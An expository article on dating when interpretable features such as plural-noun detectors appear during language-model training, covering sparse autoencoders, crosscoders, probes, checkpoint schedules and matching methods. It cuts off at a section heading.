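# Dating the birth of interpretable features during neural network training

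## What it means to date the birth of a feature

Dating the birth of a feature means finding when, during a neural network's training, a recognisable internal signal first appears, such as a response to plural nouns. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Most of that research analyses a finished network, but researchers dating features examine copies of the network saved at different points in training.

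### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. In Pythia-70M, one of the smaller models in a family often used in this research, the list has 512 numbers, so a token's activations at one layer are a point in a 512-dimensional space.

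A feature is a direction in the space of a network's activations, or sometimes a single unit (a neuron), that responds to a recognisable property of the input. If the activations reach further along some direction whenever the current word is a plural noun, that direction is a plural-noun feature. Researchers look for directions rather than just reading neurons one by one because a network seems to hold more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Nearly everyone in the area starts from this hypothesis, including Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, presented at ICLR 2026.

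A made-up layer with two neurons shows how the crowding works. Plural nouns point along (1, 0), capitalised words along (−0.5, 0.87) and words inside quotation marks along (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value rises for plural nouns and falls for the other two, so on its own it is weak evidence of which property is present. But the three directions are still distinct. A capitalised word of strength 2 gives the activation (−1, 1.74), which lies only along the direction for capitalised words.

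A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover the spokes from the activations, without labels. It has an encoder, which gives every entry in a large dictionary a score for the current activation, and a decoder, which holds one direction per entry and adds up the directions of the entries that are switched on. In the version that Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, an unreviewed preprint, use, the whole device fits on a line:

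x̂ = D · TopK(E · x + b) + c

Here x is the activation, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, b and c are learned offsets, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Other designs drop TopK and add a penalty for having many entries active at once.

Suppose the three spokes serve as both encoder and decoder, and k is 1. The activation (−1, 1.74) then gets scores of about −1, 2 and −1. Setting k to 1 keeps only the 2, and the decoder multiplies it by the capitalised-word direction, which returns the original point. If the word is both plural and capitalised, each at strength 2, the activation becomes (1, 1.74). The two correct entries then score only about 1 each, and the reconstruction fails. Superposition is readable only while few features are active at a time, which is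 why sparsity is required.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes SAEs for Pythia-70M that each have 16,384 entries, or 32 per activation dimension, and were each trained on about 200 million activations. At most 32 entries are active on any token. The arithmetic does not determine what an entry means, so someone has to read the texts that activate it most strongly and name it, and two people may choose different names.

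### Checkpoints, and two clocks that are easy to mix up

A network trains in steps. At each step it predicts a batch of tokens, and the training procedure adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a known step. One Pythia step covers about two million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Step 1,000, which comes up often in this literature, is less than 1% of the way through the run.

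Laboratories usually publish only the last checkpoint, if they publish weights at all. *Pythia* (2023) changed what outsiders could study by introducing a suite of models designed to offer intermediate checkpoints, the same order of training data for every model, and a link from each checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by then. No earlier suite met all the paper's conditions. Ge and colleagues count 154 public checkpoints per model, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The OLMo models have since added to the public checkpoints available. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart, and an OLMo-3 7B run of about 1.4 million steps and 10 trillion tokens.

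The birth of a feature is dated to a step in the network's own training, not in the training of the SAE used to detect it. Stecher and colleagues follow a network through 143,000 steps. At each checkpoint and layer they examine, they freeze the network and train a new SAE on its activations for 4,000 steps. When the SAE learns a matching entry during those 4,000 steps doesn't affect the feature's date. The SAE can still make the date wrong, because SAEs that start from different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries, and an entry can be missing at one checkpoint even though the network has the feature. One way to address this is to use crosscoders, which fit one shared dictionary to several checkpoints.

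"Persistent" is also ambiguous. A feature persists across checkpoints if it is still present in later copies of the network, and it persists across tokens if it stays active as one copy processes a text. Only persistence across checkpoints matters for dating births. The two kinds of persistence are independent. A plural-noun feature may fire for a single token yet exist in every checkpoint from step 2,000 to the end of training, while a feature for "inside a quotation" may stay active for 200 tokens in a row and be gone from the network ten thousand steps later.

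### Three events that all get called emergence

The claim that a network "learned plurals at step 1,000" could mean that plurality became readable from the activations, that a dedicated plural feature formed, or that the network began to use such a feature.

The usual test for readability is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the activations. If it does well on new examples, the property can be read from the activations, but the network may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A probe can also succeed by combining many weak signals, so its success does not show that any one direction is devoted to the property. Showing that requires an SAE or a crosscoder. Testing whether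 the network uses a feature requires an intervention, such as deleting the feature and checking whether the output changes. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) run the complementary test in their preprint *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, keeping only a selected set of concepts and checking whether the output is preserved.

Grammatical number is an example of how far apart the dates can be. The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", so the network needs to retain the information that "keys" is plural even though the singular "cabinet" comes in between.

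He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Learning to Read Out*, trained a probe for subject number at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. By step 512 the probe was close to perfect, but the model's choice between the right and the wrong verb was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers, also stayed near chance, so the first probe was detecting something the network had computed.

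The best available figure for when features form is a general one. Ge and colleagues found that most features that arise during training begin to form around step 1,000 in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025; published at ACL 2026) examines when a model uses a feature. It compares Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which is roughly step 500, step 2,000 and the end of training. One feature responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" or "bloggers". The paper estimates how much removing this feature would disturb verb agreement at each of the three points, and the estimates make up 2%, 68% and 30% of their total.

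The plural feature appears to be readable by step 512, formed from about step 1,000, and in use by about step 2,000. This sequence is only suggestive, because the three dates come from different models and different methods, and the middle one is not specific to plurals. The 2% figure alone also cannot distinguish a feature that had not yet formed from one that existed but had no effect.

A network can also use a kind of information well before it uses the feature that will eventually represent it. On the simple agreement sentences that He and colleagues used, Pythia-1B already assigned the correct verb a higher probability 80% of the time at step 1,000, so it was representing grammatical number in some way by then. Bayazit and colleagues found that the early checkpoints relied on much narrower detectors, for the ending "-ists" or the word "woman", before broader plural features replaced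 them.

Behaviour is a poor substitute for any of the three dates because it also depends on the readout, the last set of weights, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible token and is itself still changing. He et al. took a single activation from Pythia-1B at step 1,000, on the cabinet sentence, and decoded it twice. The readout from that checkpoint scored "is" higher, while the readout from the end of training scored "are" higher. Across the agreement sentences, however, the final readout's advantage vanished once they rotated it to line up with the early one. The probe results give firmer support to their wider warning that a date taken from outputs may record when the readout caught up with the feature.

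The evidence is mixed on whether the three events must come in this order. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint without peer review, tested six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints. Probes were nearly perfect from step 1,000 in all six sizes. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, a push along the probe's direction moved the answer no more than a random push did, and in four of the other five it made the answer worse. Step 1,000 was the earliest checkpoint, so there was no untrained network to compare with, and in the three largest models even the biggest effect was no larger than the measurement noise.

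The preprint *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a reason for caution when an intervention has little or no effect. The task was to recall which item in a prompt went with which name. At step 8,000 of Pythia-1.4B's training, steering toward the probe's answer corrected 56 of 298 errors, while steering at the same strength toward the true answer corrected 239. The network already responded to intervention at that step, so the lower count reflects the probe at least as much as the network.

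A network may never use some of the information that a probe can read from it. In the small bracket-matching networks of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could recover three variables, but the networks relied on only one. The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports parts of an image model that influenced its count of objects although a probe could barely read the count from them. That study compares layers of a trained model, not checkpoints from training, but it is enough to rule out a general law that information becomes readable before a model uses it. Researchers who date a feature's birth have to say which event they are dating. They also need a rule that sets a score, a threshold and a stretch of checkpoints over which the score must meet the threshold, and the field has no standard one.

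### Why anyone wants the date

Dating a feature's birth can help researchers find its cause. If a feature is absent at step 1,000 of a Pythia model's training and present at step 2,000, they can use the known data order to identify the roughly two billion tokens the model was trained on in between, and check whether the training loss (the model's prediction error) jumped during that interval. To show that a particular kind of text produced the feature, they would still have to train the model again without that text.

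Dating features also shows which structures formed early and which formed late, which can't be seen from the finished network alone. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced three abilities through the training of two OLMo-2 models, 1B and 7B. Both models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint. The ability to withhold a label when none applied appeared later in the 1B model, between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens. The last ability, retrieving a label by its class, appeared only in the 7B model. A feature's history may also matter for its function. When Stecher and colleagues deleted 49 long-lived features from Pythia-410M, the prediction error rose by 0.52 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss). Deleting a matched group of features at the same level of the feature hierarchy, but less stable during training, raised it by 0.14 nats.

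Dating features also matters for safety, because a developer who saw an unwanted feature form, such as one tied to deception, might still have time to change the data or stop the run. The evidence so far is about information that probes can read from a model, not about dedicated features. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracked probes for whether a statement is true through the training of OLMo-3 7B, and their error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage. Monitoring of this kind looks feasible, but it is not yet known whether it would give useful warning of a specific bad feature.

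In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Naomi Saphra makes the general case for studying how a model develops during training. She compares interpreting only the finished model to explaining an animal's traits without evolution. A neat-looking feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have helped early in training, when language models behave much like tables of common word sequences, and then stopped being useful. It may also be a side effect that never had a function, or it may have mattered mainly because something else depended on it. It is easy to invent a satisfying explanation for any of these from the final weights alone.

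She gives an example from her own work. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. The training runs might have been trapped in different regions, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Only intermediate checkpoints could distinguish these explanations, and they gave evidence of both. Models central to a cluster became more firmly attached to it, and some others moved to the better cluster.

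Saphra writes that causal claims still need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of a certain property, need no training history. She advises repeating any planned analysis at several checkpoints because this adds very little work. That is about right for probes but optimistic for learned dictionaries. Bayazit and colleagues put the time for one crosscoder on a 1B model at about six hours on a high-end GPU for two checkpoints and twelve hours for three, and Pythia has 154 checkpoints.

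## Choosing checkpoints and following one feature across them

Analysing each checkpoint takes computing time, so most studies use only some of those available. The choice of checkpoints limits how precisely features can be dated. If a feature is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, it formed somewhere in between, and further analysis of those two checkpoints cannot narrow the gap. Researchers also have to decide whether features found at different checkpoints are the same feature. There are four main ways to do this, and each introduces a different kind of dating error.

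### Spacing the checkpoints

The 154 checkpoints of each *Pythia* model come from step 0, steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The early doubling suits the problem because features turn over much faster at the start of training. Stecher and colleagues estimate that births per step fall about 40-fold in roughly the first 1% of training. Doubling makes every date uncertain by the same factor. A feature that first appears at step 64 formed after step 32, and one that first appears at step 512 formed after step 256. Even spacing makes every date uncertain by the same number of steps, which is fine late in a run but coarse near the start.

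Pythia's schedule is weakest where the two spacings meet. It has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, at step 1,000, and Ge and colleagues find that most features start to form in this period. A feature that is missing at step 512 and present at step 1,000 could have formed at any point in about a billion tokens of training. The gaps between checkpoints don't shrink to 10% of the elapsed training until step 10,000. About 100 checkpoints, each 10% later than the last, would have given that precision from step 10 to the end.

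Some other models have more closely spaced early checkpoints than Pythia. In the preprint *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used both Pythia and Stanford's replications of GPT-2. Each replication has 609 checkpoints, including 29 between steps 512 and 2,000, although a step may not cover the same amount of text as in Pythia.

Suppose a researcher has only steps 0, 1,000 and 10,000, the first three of the seven checkpoints that Stecher and colleagues used. Features that formed at steps 50 and 950 get the same date, and so do features that formed at steps 1,100 and 9,900. A feature that formed at step 200 and dissolved by step 700 does not appear in any of the three checkpoints. One that appeared at step 1,500, vanished at 4,000 and came back at 9,000 appears to have formed only once. Ge and colleagues describe a similar pattern in features that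 are present from random initialization, whose strength drops suddenly around step 128 and then recovers. A researcher with only steps 0 and 1,000 would miss the drop.

Published schedules compromise by sampling early training more densely than late training. Ge and colleagues kept all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 after it. The later checkpoints are roughly 7,000 steps apart between steps 14,000 and 34,000 and 14,000 apart from step 47,000 on, so the study dates late features much less precisely than early ones. For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues list every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about every fifth one after that.

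Bayazit and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy on verb agreement and the similarity of its activations between checkpoints, then picked the checkpoints where these shifted. For Pythia-1B, the chosen checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. This is a sensible way to study one ability on a small budget. But a feature that forms while accuracy is flat could appear anywhere between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which is nearly the whole run. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose.

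### Fixing the target in advance

The simplest way to follow a feature across checkpoints is to decide beforehand what it should respond to. The researcher labels a set of sentences, say by whether the subject is plural, and fits a new probe to the same sentences at every checkpoint. Because the labels stay the same, the researcher doesn't have to work out which feature in one checkpoint corresponds to which in the next.

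This method also takes the least compute. Probes are small enough to fit at all 154 Pythia checkpoints, but fewer are often enough. If the score crosses its threshold only once, a researcher can find the crossing with about eight probes by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half that cannot contain the crossing, and repeating.

Each checkpoint needs a new probe because feature directions move during training. In Ge and colleagues' data, most features' directions before step 1,000 are nearly at right angles to their directions afterwards. An early network could therefore represent plurals well and still score close to zero on the plural direction from the finished model. He and colleagues ran into a related problem with the readout weights of Pythia-160M. Their SAE, trained on the final checkpoint, reconstructed the final weights well but failed on the early ones.

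This method typically goes wrong when a researcher assumes that a probe trained on the same label is detecting the same feature at every checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, narrow detectors such as the one for "-ists" appeared before the broad plural feature. A probe for plurals might do well in both periods, first by combining narrow detectors and then by using the broad feature. Its score would show no break, so the researcher would date the broad feature too early. Probes also cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to label.

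### Matching separately trained dictionaries

A researcher can find features without naming them first by training a separate SAE at each checkpoint. But the entries in an SAE's dictionary come in no particular order, so entry 40 at one checkpoint need not represent the same feature as entry 40 at the next.

One response is to compare whole SAE dictionaries across checkpoints instead of following individual features. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at six checkpoints of a Japanese and English model, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Early on, most dictionary entries fired on both languages, but on more or less random tokens. By mid-training, more entries were specific to one language. Towards the end, the share that fired on both rose again, and these entries captured meanings common to the two languages. These counts can show that a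 type of feature has become common, but they don't give a birth date for any single feature.

Dating one requires a measure of how alike two entries are. Cosine similarity compares their decoder directions: it is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Activation correlation compares when the entries fire. The researcher runs the same tokens through both checkpoints, records each entry's activation on every token, and computes

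r(u, v) = Σ (uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √( Σ (uₛ − ū)² · Σ (vₛ − v̄)² )

where uₛ and vₛ are the two activations on token s, and ū and v̄ are their averages. Correlation is usually the safer choice across training, since a feature can go on firing on the same words while its direction rotates. Stecher and colleagues match on correlation for this reason.

The next step is to turn the similarities into pairs. Say the earlier dictionary has entries for plural nouns, capitalised words and words inside quotation marks, and the later one has entries X, Y and Z, with these made-up correlations:

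| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Capitalised words | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Inside quotation marks | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If every earlier entry takes its most similar partner, plural nouns and capitalised words both get X, and nothing gets Y. Hungarian assignment, an algorithm Harold Kuhn published in 1955, instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If plural nouns keep X, the best possible total is 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 1.40. Pairing plural nouns with Y (their second-best partner), capitalised words with X and quotation marks with Z gives 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.85, the highest total of the six possible pairings.

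The algorithm gives every entry a partner, however poor the match, so the researcher also needs a cut-off. At 0.5, the value Stecher and colleagues use, the first two pairs pass and the third fails. The quotation feature then counts as dead and Z as newly born. If Z is really the same feature, which the later SAE learned less cleanly, both events are false. A missed match is the typical error of this method, and it produces both a false death and a false birth, whose date looks as plausible as a real one.

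There is no standard cosine cut-off for matching features. The preprint *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) requires a cosine above 0.7 when comparing SAEs trained from different seeds. Its stricter rule matches the entries once by encoder and once by decoder, and accepts only pairs on which the two results agree and both cosines exceed 0.7. The threshold matters because agreement between the two results shows only that a pair is the best available match, as the preprint *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Far more pairs can agree than are strongly aligned.

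The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than the cut-off. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), another preprint on SAE seeds, replaced nearest-neighbour matching with Hungarian assignment, and 97.8% of the features matched under either method were matched under both. Nearest-neighbour matching also takes much less computation, because Hungarian assignment has to find the best combination of pairs, and two dictionaries of 16,384 entries have about 268 million possible pairs.

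That comparison used a single fixed network, however, and features can split during training. If an early plural feature splits into one for people and one for objects, one-to-one matching assigns the whole history to one of them and records the other as a birth. Linking both later features to the same ancestor avoids this, but the history then branches. The preprint *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also notes that specific dictionary entries can absorb general ones. A plural-noun entry may stop firing on "students" because the dictionary now has a separate entry for that word. The plural-noun entry's correlation with its earlier version then falls, even if the network still represents "students" as a plural.

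Differences between SAE seeds also cause failed matches. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, only about 20% of entries had a partner with cosine above 0.9 in an SAE trained from another seed, and that share had risen with longer training. A researcher who trains small SAEs briefly will therefore record more births than one who trains them for longer.

Long chains make this worse. If a true match passes the cut-off 95% of the time, a lineage survives six transitions 74% of the time and 31 transitions only 20% of the time. Closer checkpoints are more similar, which helps, but failures caused by SAE training remain however close the checkpoints are. A denser schedule can therefore make real dates more precise but also add false ones.

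A chain of matches between consecutive checkpoints can also link uncorrelated features. If the features at checkpoints one and two correlate at 0.7, and those at two and three do as well, the correlation between the features at one and three can still be about zero (the lowest possible value is 0.7² − (1 − 0.7²), or −0.02). Comparing the first and last features in a lineage directly catches this and takes almost no extra compute.

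Training the SAEs takes the most compute. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model, Inaba and colleagues needed about an hour on two A100 GPUs to train each SAE. At that rate, covering 154 checkpoints would take nearly a week for one layer.

### Starting each dictionary from the last one

Xu and colleagues designed SAE-Track to avoid matching features between checkpoints and to reduce most of the computation. They train one SAE from scratch on the untrained network, then use its weights to initialize an SAE at the next checkpoint, which needs only brief training. They repeat this to the end of the run. Because each SAE starts from the previous one's weights, entry 40 in the dictionary keeps tracking the same feature, and the feature's history is the list of texts that activate that entry at each checkpoint.

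The first SAE for Pythia-410M took 300 million training tokens, the next four took 5 million each, and the rest took 15 million each. The total for the 57 checkpoints in the listed schedule is about 1.1 billion tokens. Training all 57 SAEs from scratch at 300 million tokens each would take about 17 billion.

The justification is that activations change only slightly from one training step to the next. Let η be the learning rate, G an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and L the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can be magnified in the activations. One step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by at most ηG, so it moves any activation by at most ηLG. Lowering the learning rate can make this limit as small as one likes. The argument is weaker in practice because most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which multiplies the limit by 1,000, and because Pythia's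 developers used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update. Xu and colleagues offer the result as motivation and accept that real training may depart from it.

They separate two types of feature. A token-level feature fires mostly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature fires on several related ones, as when both "authentication" and "getRole()" activate a feature for user authentication. The training history then falls into three phases:

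- In the initialization and warm-up phase, token-level features already exist and most other entries fire on noise. Even an untrained network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can pick out the occurrences of a single word.
- In the emergent phase, concept-level features begin to form. The examples come from steps 5,000 to 11,000.
- In the convergent phase, both types settle into stable meanings.

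Entries follow one of three paths through these phases. Some keep the same token throughout, which the paper calls maintaining. Some shift from one meaning to another. Others start as noise and gradually gather around a token or a concept, which the paper calls grouping.

To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues take the 25 examples that activate an entry most strongly at the end of training and go back to see how similar the network's activations on those examples were at each earlier checkpoint:

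M(t) = average similarity among the 25 examples at t − average similarity among random examples

The measure is usually cosine similarity. If the 25 examples average 0.35 at step 0 and random examples average 0.30, the score is the difference, 0.05. If the averages at the end are 0.70 and 0.20, the score is 0.50. In the paper, token-level features score high from the start, while concept-level features start low, rise and level off. The curves are mostly smooth, and Xu and colleagues conclude that features form mainly gradually. They found broadly the same pattern in other layers and in Pythia models with 160M to 1.4B parameters.

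The version that compares activations is the most useful part of the method for dating, because it uses an SAE only once, to choose the 25 examples. Problems with the intermediate SAEs therefore cannot affect it. But a feature must still exist at the end of training to have 25 examples, so this version cannot date features that appeared and later disappeared.

Two distortions affect the score itself. Xu and colleagues illustrate the first with an entry whose examples are ten words ending in "-ing" and fifteen ending in "-ed". Of the 300 pairs, 150 have the same ending, and these are alike before the network has learned that the two endings have anything in common, so the score starts too high. The second distortion appeared in the smaller of the GPT-2 models. Early in its training, all activations pointed in nearly the same direction, so the average for random examples approached 1 and the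 score fell to almost nothing for every feature. A researcher who didn't check the random average would wrongly conclude that the features had all disappeared and then formed together.

Xu and colleagues compared each entry's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase and then levelled off. They call a feature "formed" once it has the meaning it keeps to the end, and they found that the directions of formed features keep changing. Dating a feature by when it reaches its final direction will therefore give a later date than dating it by when it acquires its final meaning.

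With warm starting, the dictionary may stay the same across checkpoints only because the researcher copied it. Xu and colleagues tested for this by running the procedure backwards, from the final SAE to the first checkpoint, and the overall curves looked much the same. This is good evidence against the worry that early features use up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones, but it doesn't show that an individual feature would get the same date in both directions. Comparing the two dates for each feature would be a stricter test.

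The typical error is to assume that an entry with the same number still has the same meaning. At step 0, one entry in Pythia-410M fired on the token "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end of training it had the same number but fired only on "firm" in the sense of a company. A researcher who relied on the number would date the company feature to step 0. To avoid this error, someone has to reread the activating texts at each checkpoint, which is slow and partly a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues say that strict tracking of the earliest features isn't feasible and that they built SAE-Track as a tool for studying dynamics.

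### Training one dictionary on every checkpoint

The remaining approach is to train a single dictionary on all the checkpoints together. The simplest version appears in the preprint *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which pools activations from a base model and its later checkpoints, trains one ordinary SAE on the pool, and freezes it. Each dictionary entry therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint. That may be reasonable when later training changes a finished model only a little, but it works poorly for the first few thousand steps of training, when feature directions rotate so much.

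A crosscoder solves this by giving each entry a separate direction at every checkpoint. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, with t for the checkpoint and aₜ(x) for its activation on token x, the version that Ge and colleagues use is:

f(x) = σ( Σₜ Eₜ · aₜ(x) + b )

âₜ(x) = Dₜ · f(x) + cₜ

loss = Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ · Σₜ Σᵢ Ω( fᵢ(x) · ‖dₜ,ᵢ‖ )

The first line combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of scores, and σ removes the weak ones. The second line rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that shared list, using a separate decoder for each. In the third line, the first sum is the reconstruction error. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalizes each entry's score fᵢ multiplied by the length, or norm, of its direction dₜ,ᵢ at that checkpoint.

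The scores do not depend on the checkpoint, so an entry is active on a token either at every checkpoint or at none. Only the decoder can represent a feature's absence early in training, which it does by shrinking the entry's direction towards zero at those checkpoints. Plotting the norm of that direction against the training step gives a strength curve for the feature.

As a simplified case, suppose one entry has a score of 2 on some token, and a checkpoint's activation contains that feature with length 2s. If the decoder direction has norm n, and Ω leaves its input unchanged as in Bayazit and colleagues' version, the loss from this entry is 4(s − n)² + 2λn. The loss is smallest at n = s − λ/4, or at zero if s is below λ/4. Take λ = 0.4 and true strengths of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints. The norms are then 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.9. The curve has the right shape, but the penalty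 reduces the norm to zero at the second checkpoint, so the feature appears one checkpoint late. Ge and colleagues use a gentler penalty, and their design leaves small positive norms even where a feature is absent, so a researcher can't date a feature by the first value above zero in their curves.

They also checked the curves against probes. For each entry in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the entry was active. Probe error fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. The standard deviation was 0.15, so the agreement is good for most features but noticeably weaker for some.

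For two checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues describe a simpler measure, the relative decoder norm. It is the feature's decoder norm at the later checkpoint divided by the sum of its norms at both. For example, an earlier norm of 0.2 and a later norm of 0.6 give 0.75. A value near 1 means the feature belongs mainly to the later checkpoint, and a value near 0.5 means both have it about equally.

The main drawback of a crosscoder is its size. Ge and colleagues' largest has 98,304 entries, each with an encoder and a decoder direction of 768 numbers at each of 32 checkpoints. That makes about 4.8 billion parameters to study a model with 160 million. Covering all 154 checkpoints would take about 23 billion. Sharing entries across checkpoints does not seem to make reconstructions worse, at least when the checkpoints are closely spaced, since Ge and colleagues' reconstructions were about as good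 as those of separate SAEs. Bayazit and colleagues, whose checkpoints were much further apart, found that larger gaps led to more entries that never activate and somewhat worse reconstructions.

Crosscoders can also split a single feature over time. Ge and colleagues found three entries that all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each exists for only one stretch of training, and the stretches don't overlap. When the team searched for entries pointing in similar directions, they found exactly one active at nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000. This suggests a single feature whose firing pattern changed slightly, although the curves appear to show one feature disappearing abruptly as the next is born. Larger dictionaries split the feature into more entries. Ge and colleagues consider such cases rare and mostly confined to features that fire very often. Still, when a birth coincides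 with the disappearance of a similar entry, the researcher should compare their directions before accepting the birth.

Short-lived features are a problem for a different reason, which is that the dictionary is trained to reduce the total error across checkpoints, and an entry for a feature present at 25 checkpoints reduces it far more than an entry for a feature present at one. Which features count as short-lived depends on the checkpoint schedule. In Ge and colleagues' selection, a feature that lasts from step 1,000 to step 9,000 is present at nine checkpoints, while one that lasts just as long near the end of training may be present at only one or none.

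The shared scores can also make a feature seem to exist earlier than it does. The crosscoder reconstructs early activations using scores that come partly from later checkpoints, where the network may distinguish plurals clearly. If the early activations for those same words merely have something in common, such as frequent endings, the decoder can use the plural entry to reproduce it, which gives the entry a positive norm before any plural feature exists. Probes that use one checkpoint at a time partly guard against this error because they don't use later activations, but their labels still come from the crosscoder.

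Probes could also narrow the dates, although Ge and colleagues did not use them for this. Suppose a strength curve places a feature's birth between two checkpoints late in training, about 14,000 steps apart. Pythia has about 13 saved checkpoints in that gap that the crosscoder did not use. A researcher could fit a probe at each of them, using the crosscoder's scores as labels, and narrow the gap to 1,000 steps without training another dictionary.

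## Choosing the score that shows a feature is present

A researcher who can follow a feature across checkpoints still needs a presence score, a number measured at each checkpoint to show whether the feature is present. There are nine main candidates. A feature can score high on one long before it scores high on another, so its birth date depends on the choice of score as well as the choice of checkpoints.

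In the formulas below, fₜ(x) is the feature's activation on token x at checkpoint t, dₜ is its decoder direction, T is the last checkpoint, and N is the number of tokens in a fixed sample of text.

### Firing frequency

The simplest score is how often the feature is active:

frequency(t) = (number of tokens with fₜ(x) > ε) / N

Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive if its activation exceeds 0.000001 on at least 100 of 20,000 sampled tokens (0.5%). The score requires no labels and no comparison with the final model, so it can detect features that later vanish.

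The 0.5% requirement is stricter than it looks, because the SAEs for Pythia-160M have 49,152 entries and at most 32 are active on any token. The average entry therefore fires on at most 0.065% of tokens, or 13 in the sample, and at most 6,400 of the 49,152 entries can reach 0.5%. A feature for one surname or one programming keyword would probably count as absent throughout training.

Frequency also doesn't measure what a feature fires on. The "firm" entry that Xu and colleagues followed fired on every sense of the word at first and only on companies at the end. Such narrowing lowers the frequency just as the more specific feature forms. In a TopK dictionary, an entry can also stop firing because 32 others now score higher, even if the network's activations are as large along its direction as before.

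### Decoder norm

In a crosscoder, the length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint shows how strongly the activations contain it. SAEs that fix every direction's length at 1, as Stecher and colleagues' do, cannot provide this score. The usual form divides by the feature's own maximum:

strength(t) = ‖dₜ‖ / (largest ‖dₜ′‖ at any checkpoint t′)

He and colleagues explain that the division is necessary because doubling a feature's scores while halving its directions at every checkpoint leaves all the reconstructions unchanged, so only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful, not its height. The drawback is that the date then depends on the rest of the run. If a feature's norm is 0.5 at step 10,000 and peaks at 0.9, it has passed half its maximum by step 10,000. If further training raises the peak to 1.2, half the maximum becomes 0.6, and the norm at step 10,000 falls short of it.

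A feature may be present even when its norm is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder that penalizes norms. Judging by the norms, 3,176 entries appeared specific to the chat model, but most were not. Sometimes the penalty had shrunk a weak direction to zero. In other cases, the crosscoder was using different entries to reconstruct the same information in the base model.

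Their check, Latent Scaling, takes the direction from the model that has the feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the other model's activations. With checkpoints in place of the two models, it becomes:

β(t) = the value of β that minimizes Σₓ ‖β · f(x) · d_T − aₜ(x)‖²

ν(t) = β(t) / β(T)

In the simplified crosscoder from the previous section, a feature had true strengths of 0.05, 0.3 and 1.0 at the last three checkpoints, and the penalty reduced its norms to 0, 0.2 and 0.9. Dividing these norms by the largest gives 0, 0.22 and 1. Latent Scaling gives the true proportions of 0.05, 0.3 and 1 because its fit has no penalty.

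That example assumes the feature's direction stays fixed. Directions rotate a lot early in pretraining, so fitting the final direction to an early checkpoint could miss a feature that is present. Latent Scaling is safer between neighbouring checkpoints later in the run. Minder and colleagues also found that training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the most active entries across a batch of text instead of penalizing norms, avoided most of the problem.

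### Similarity to the final feature

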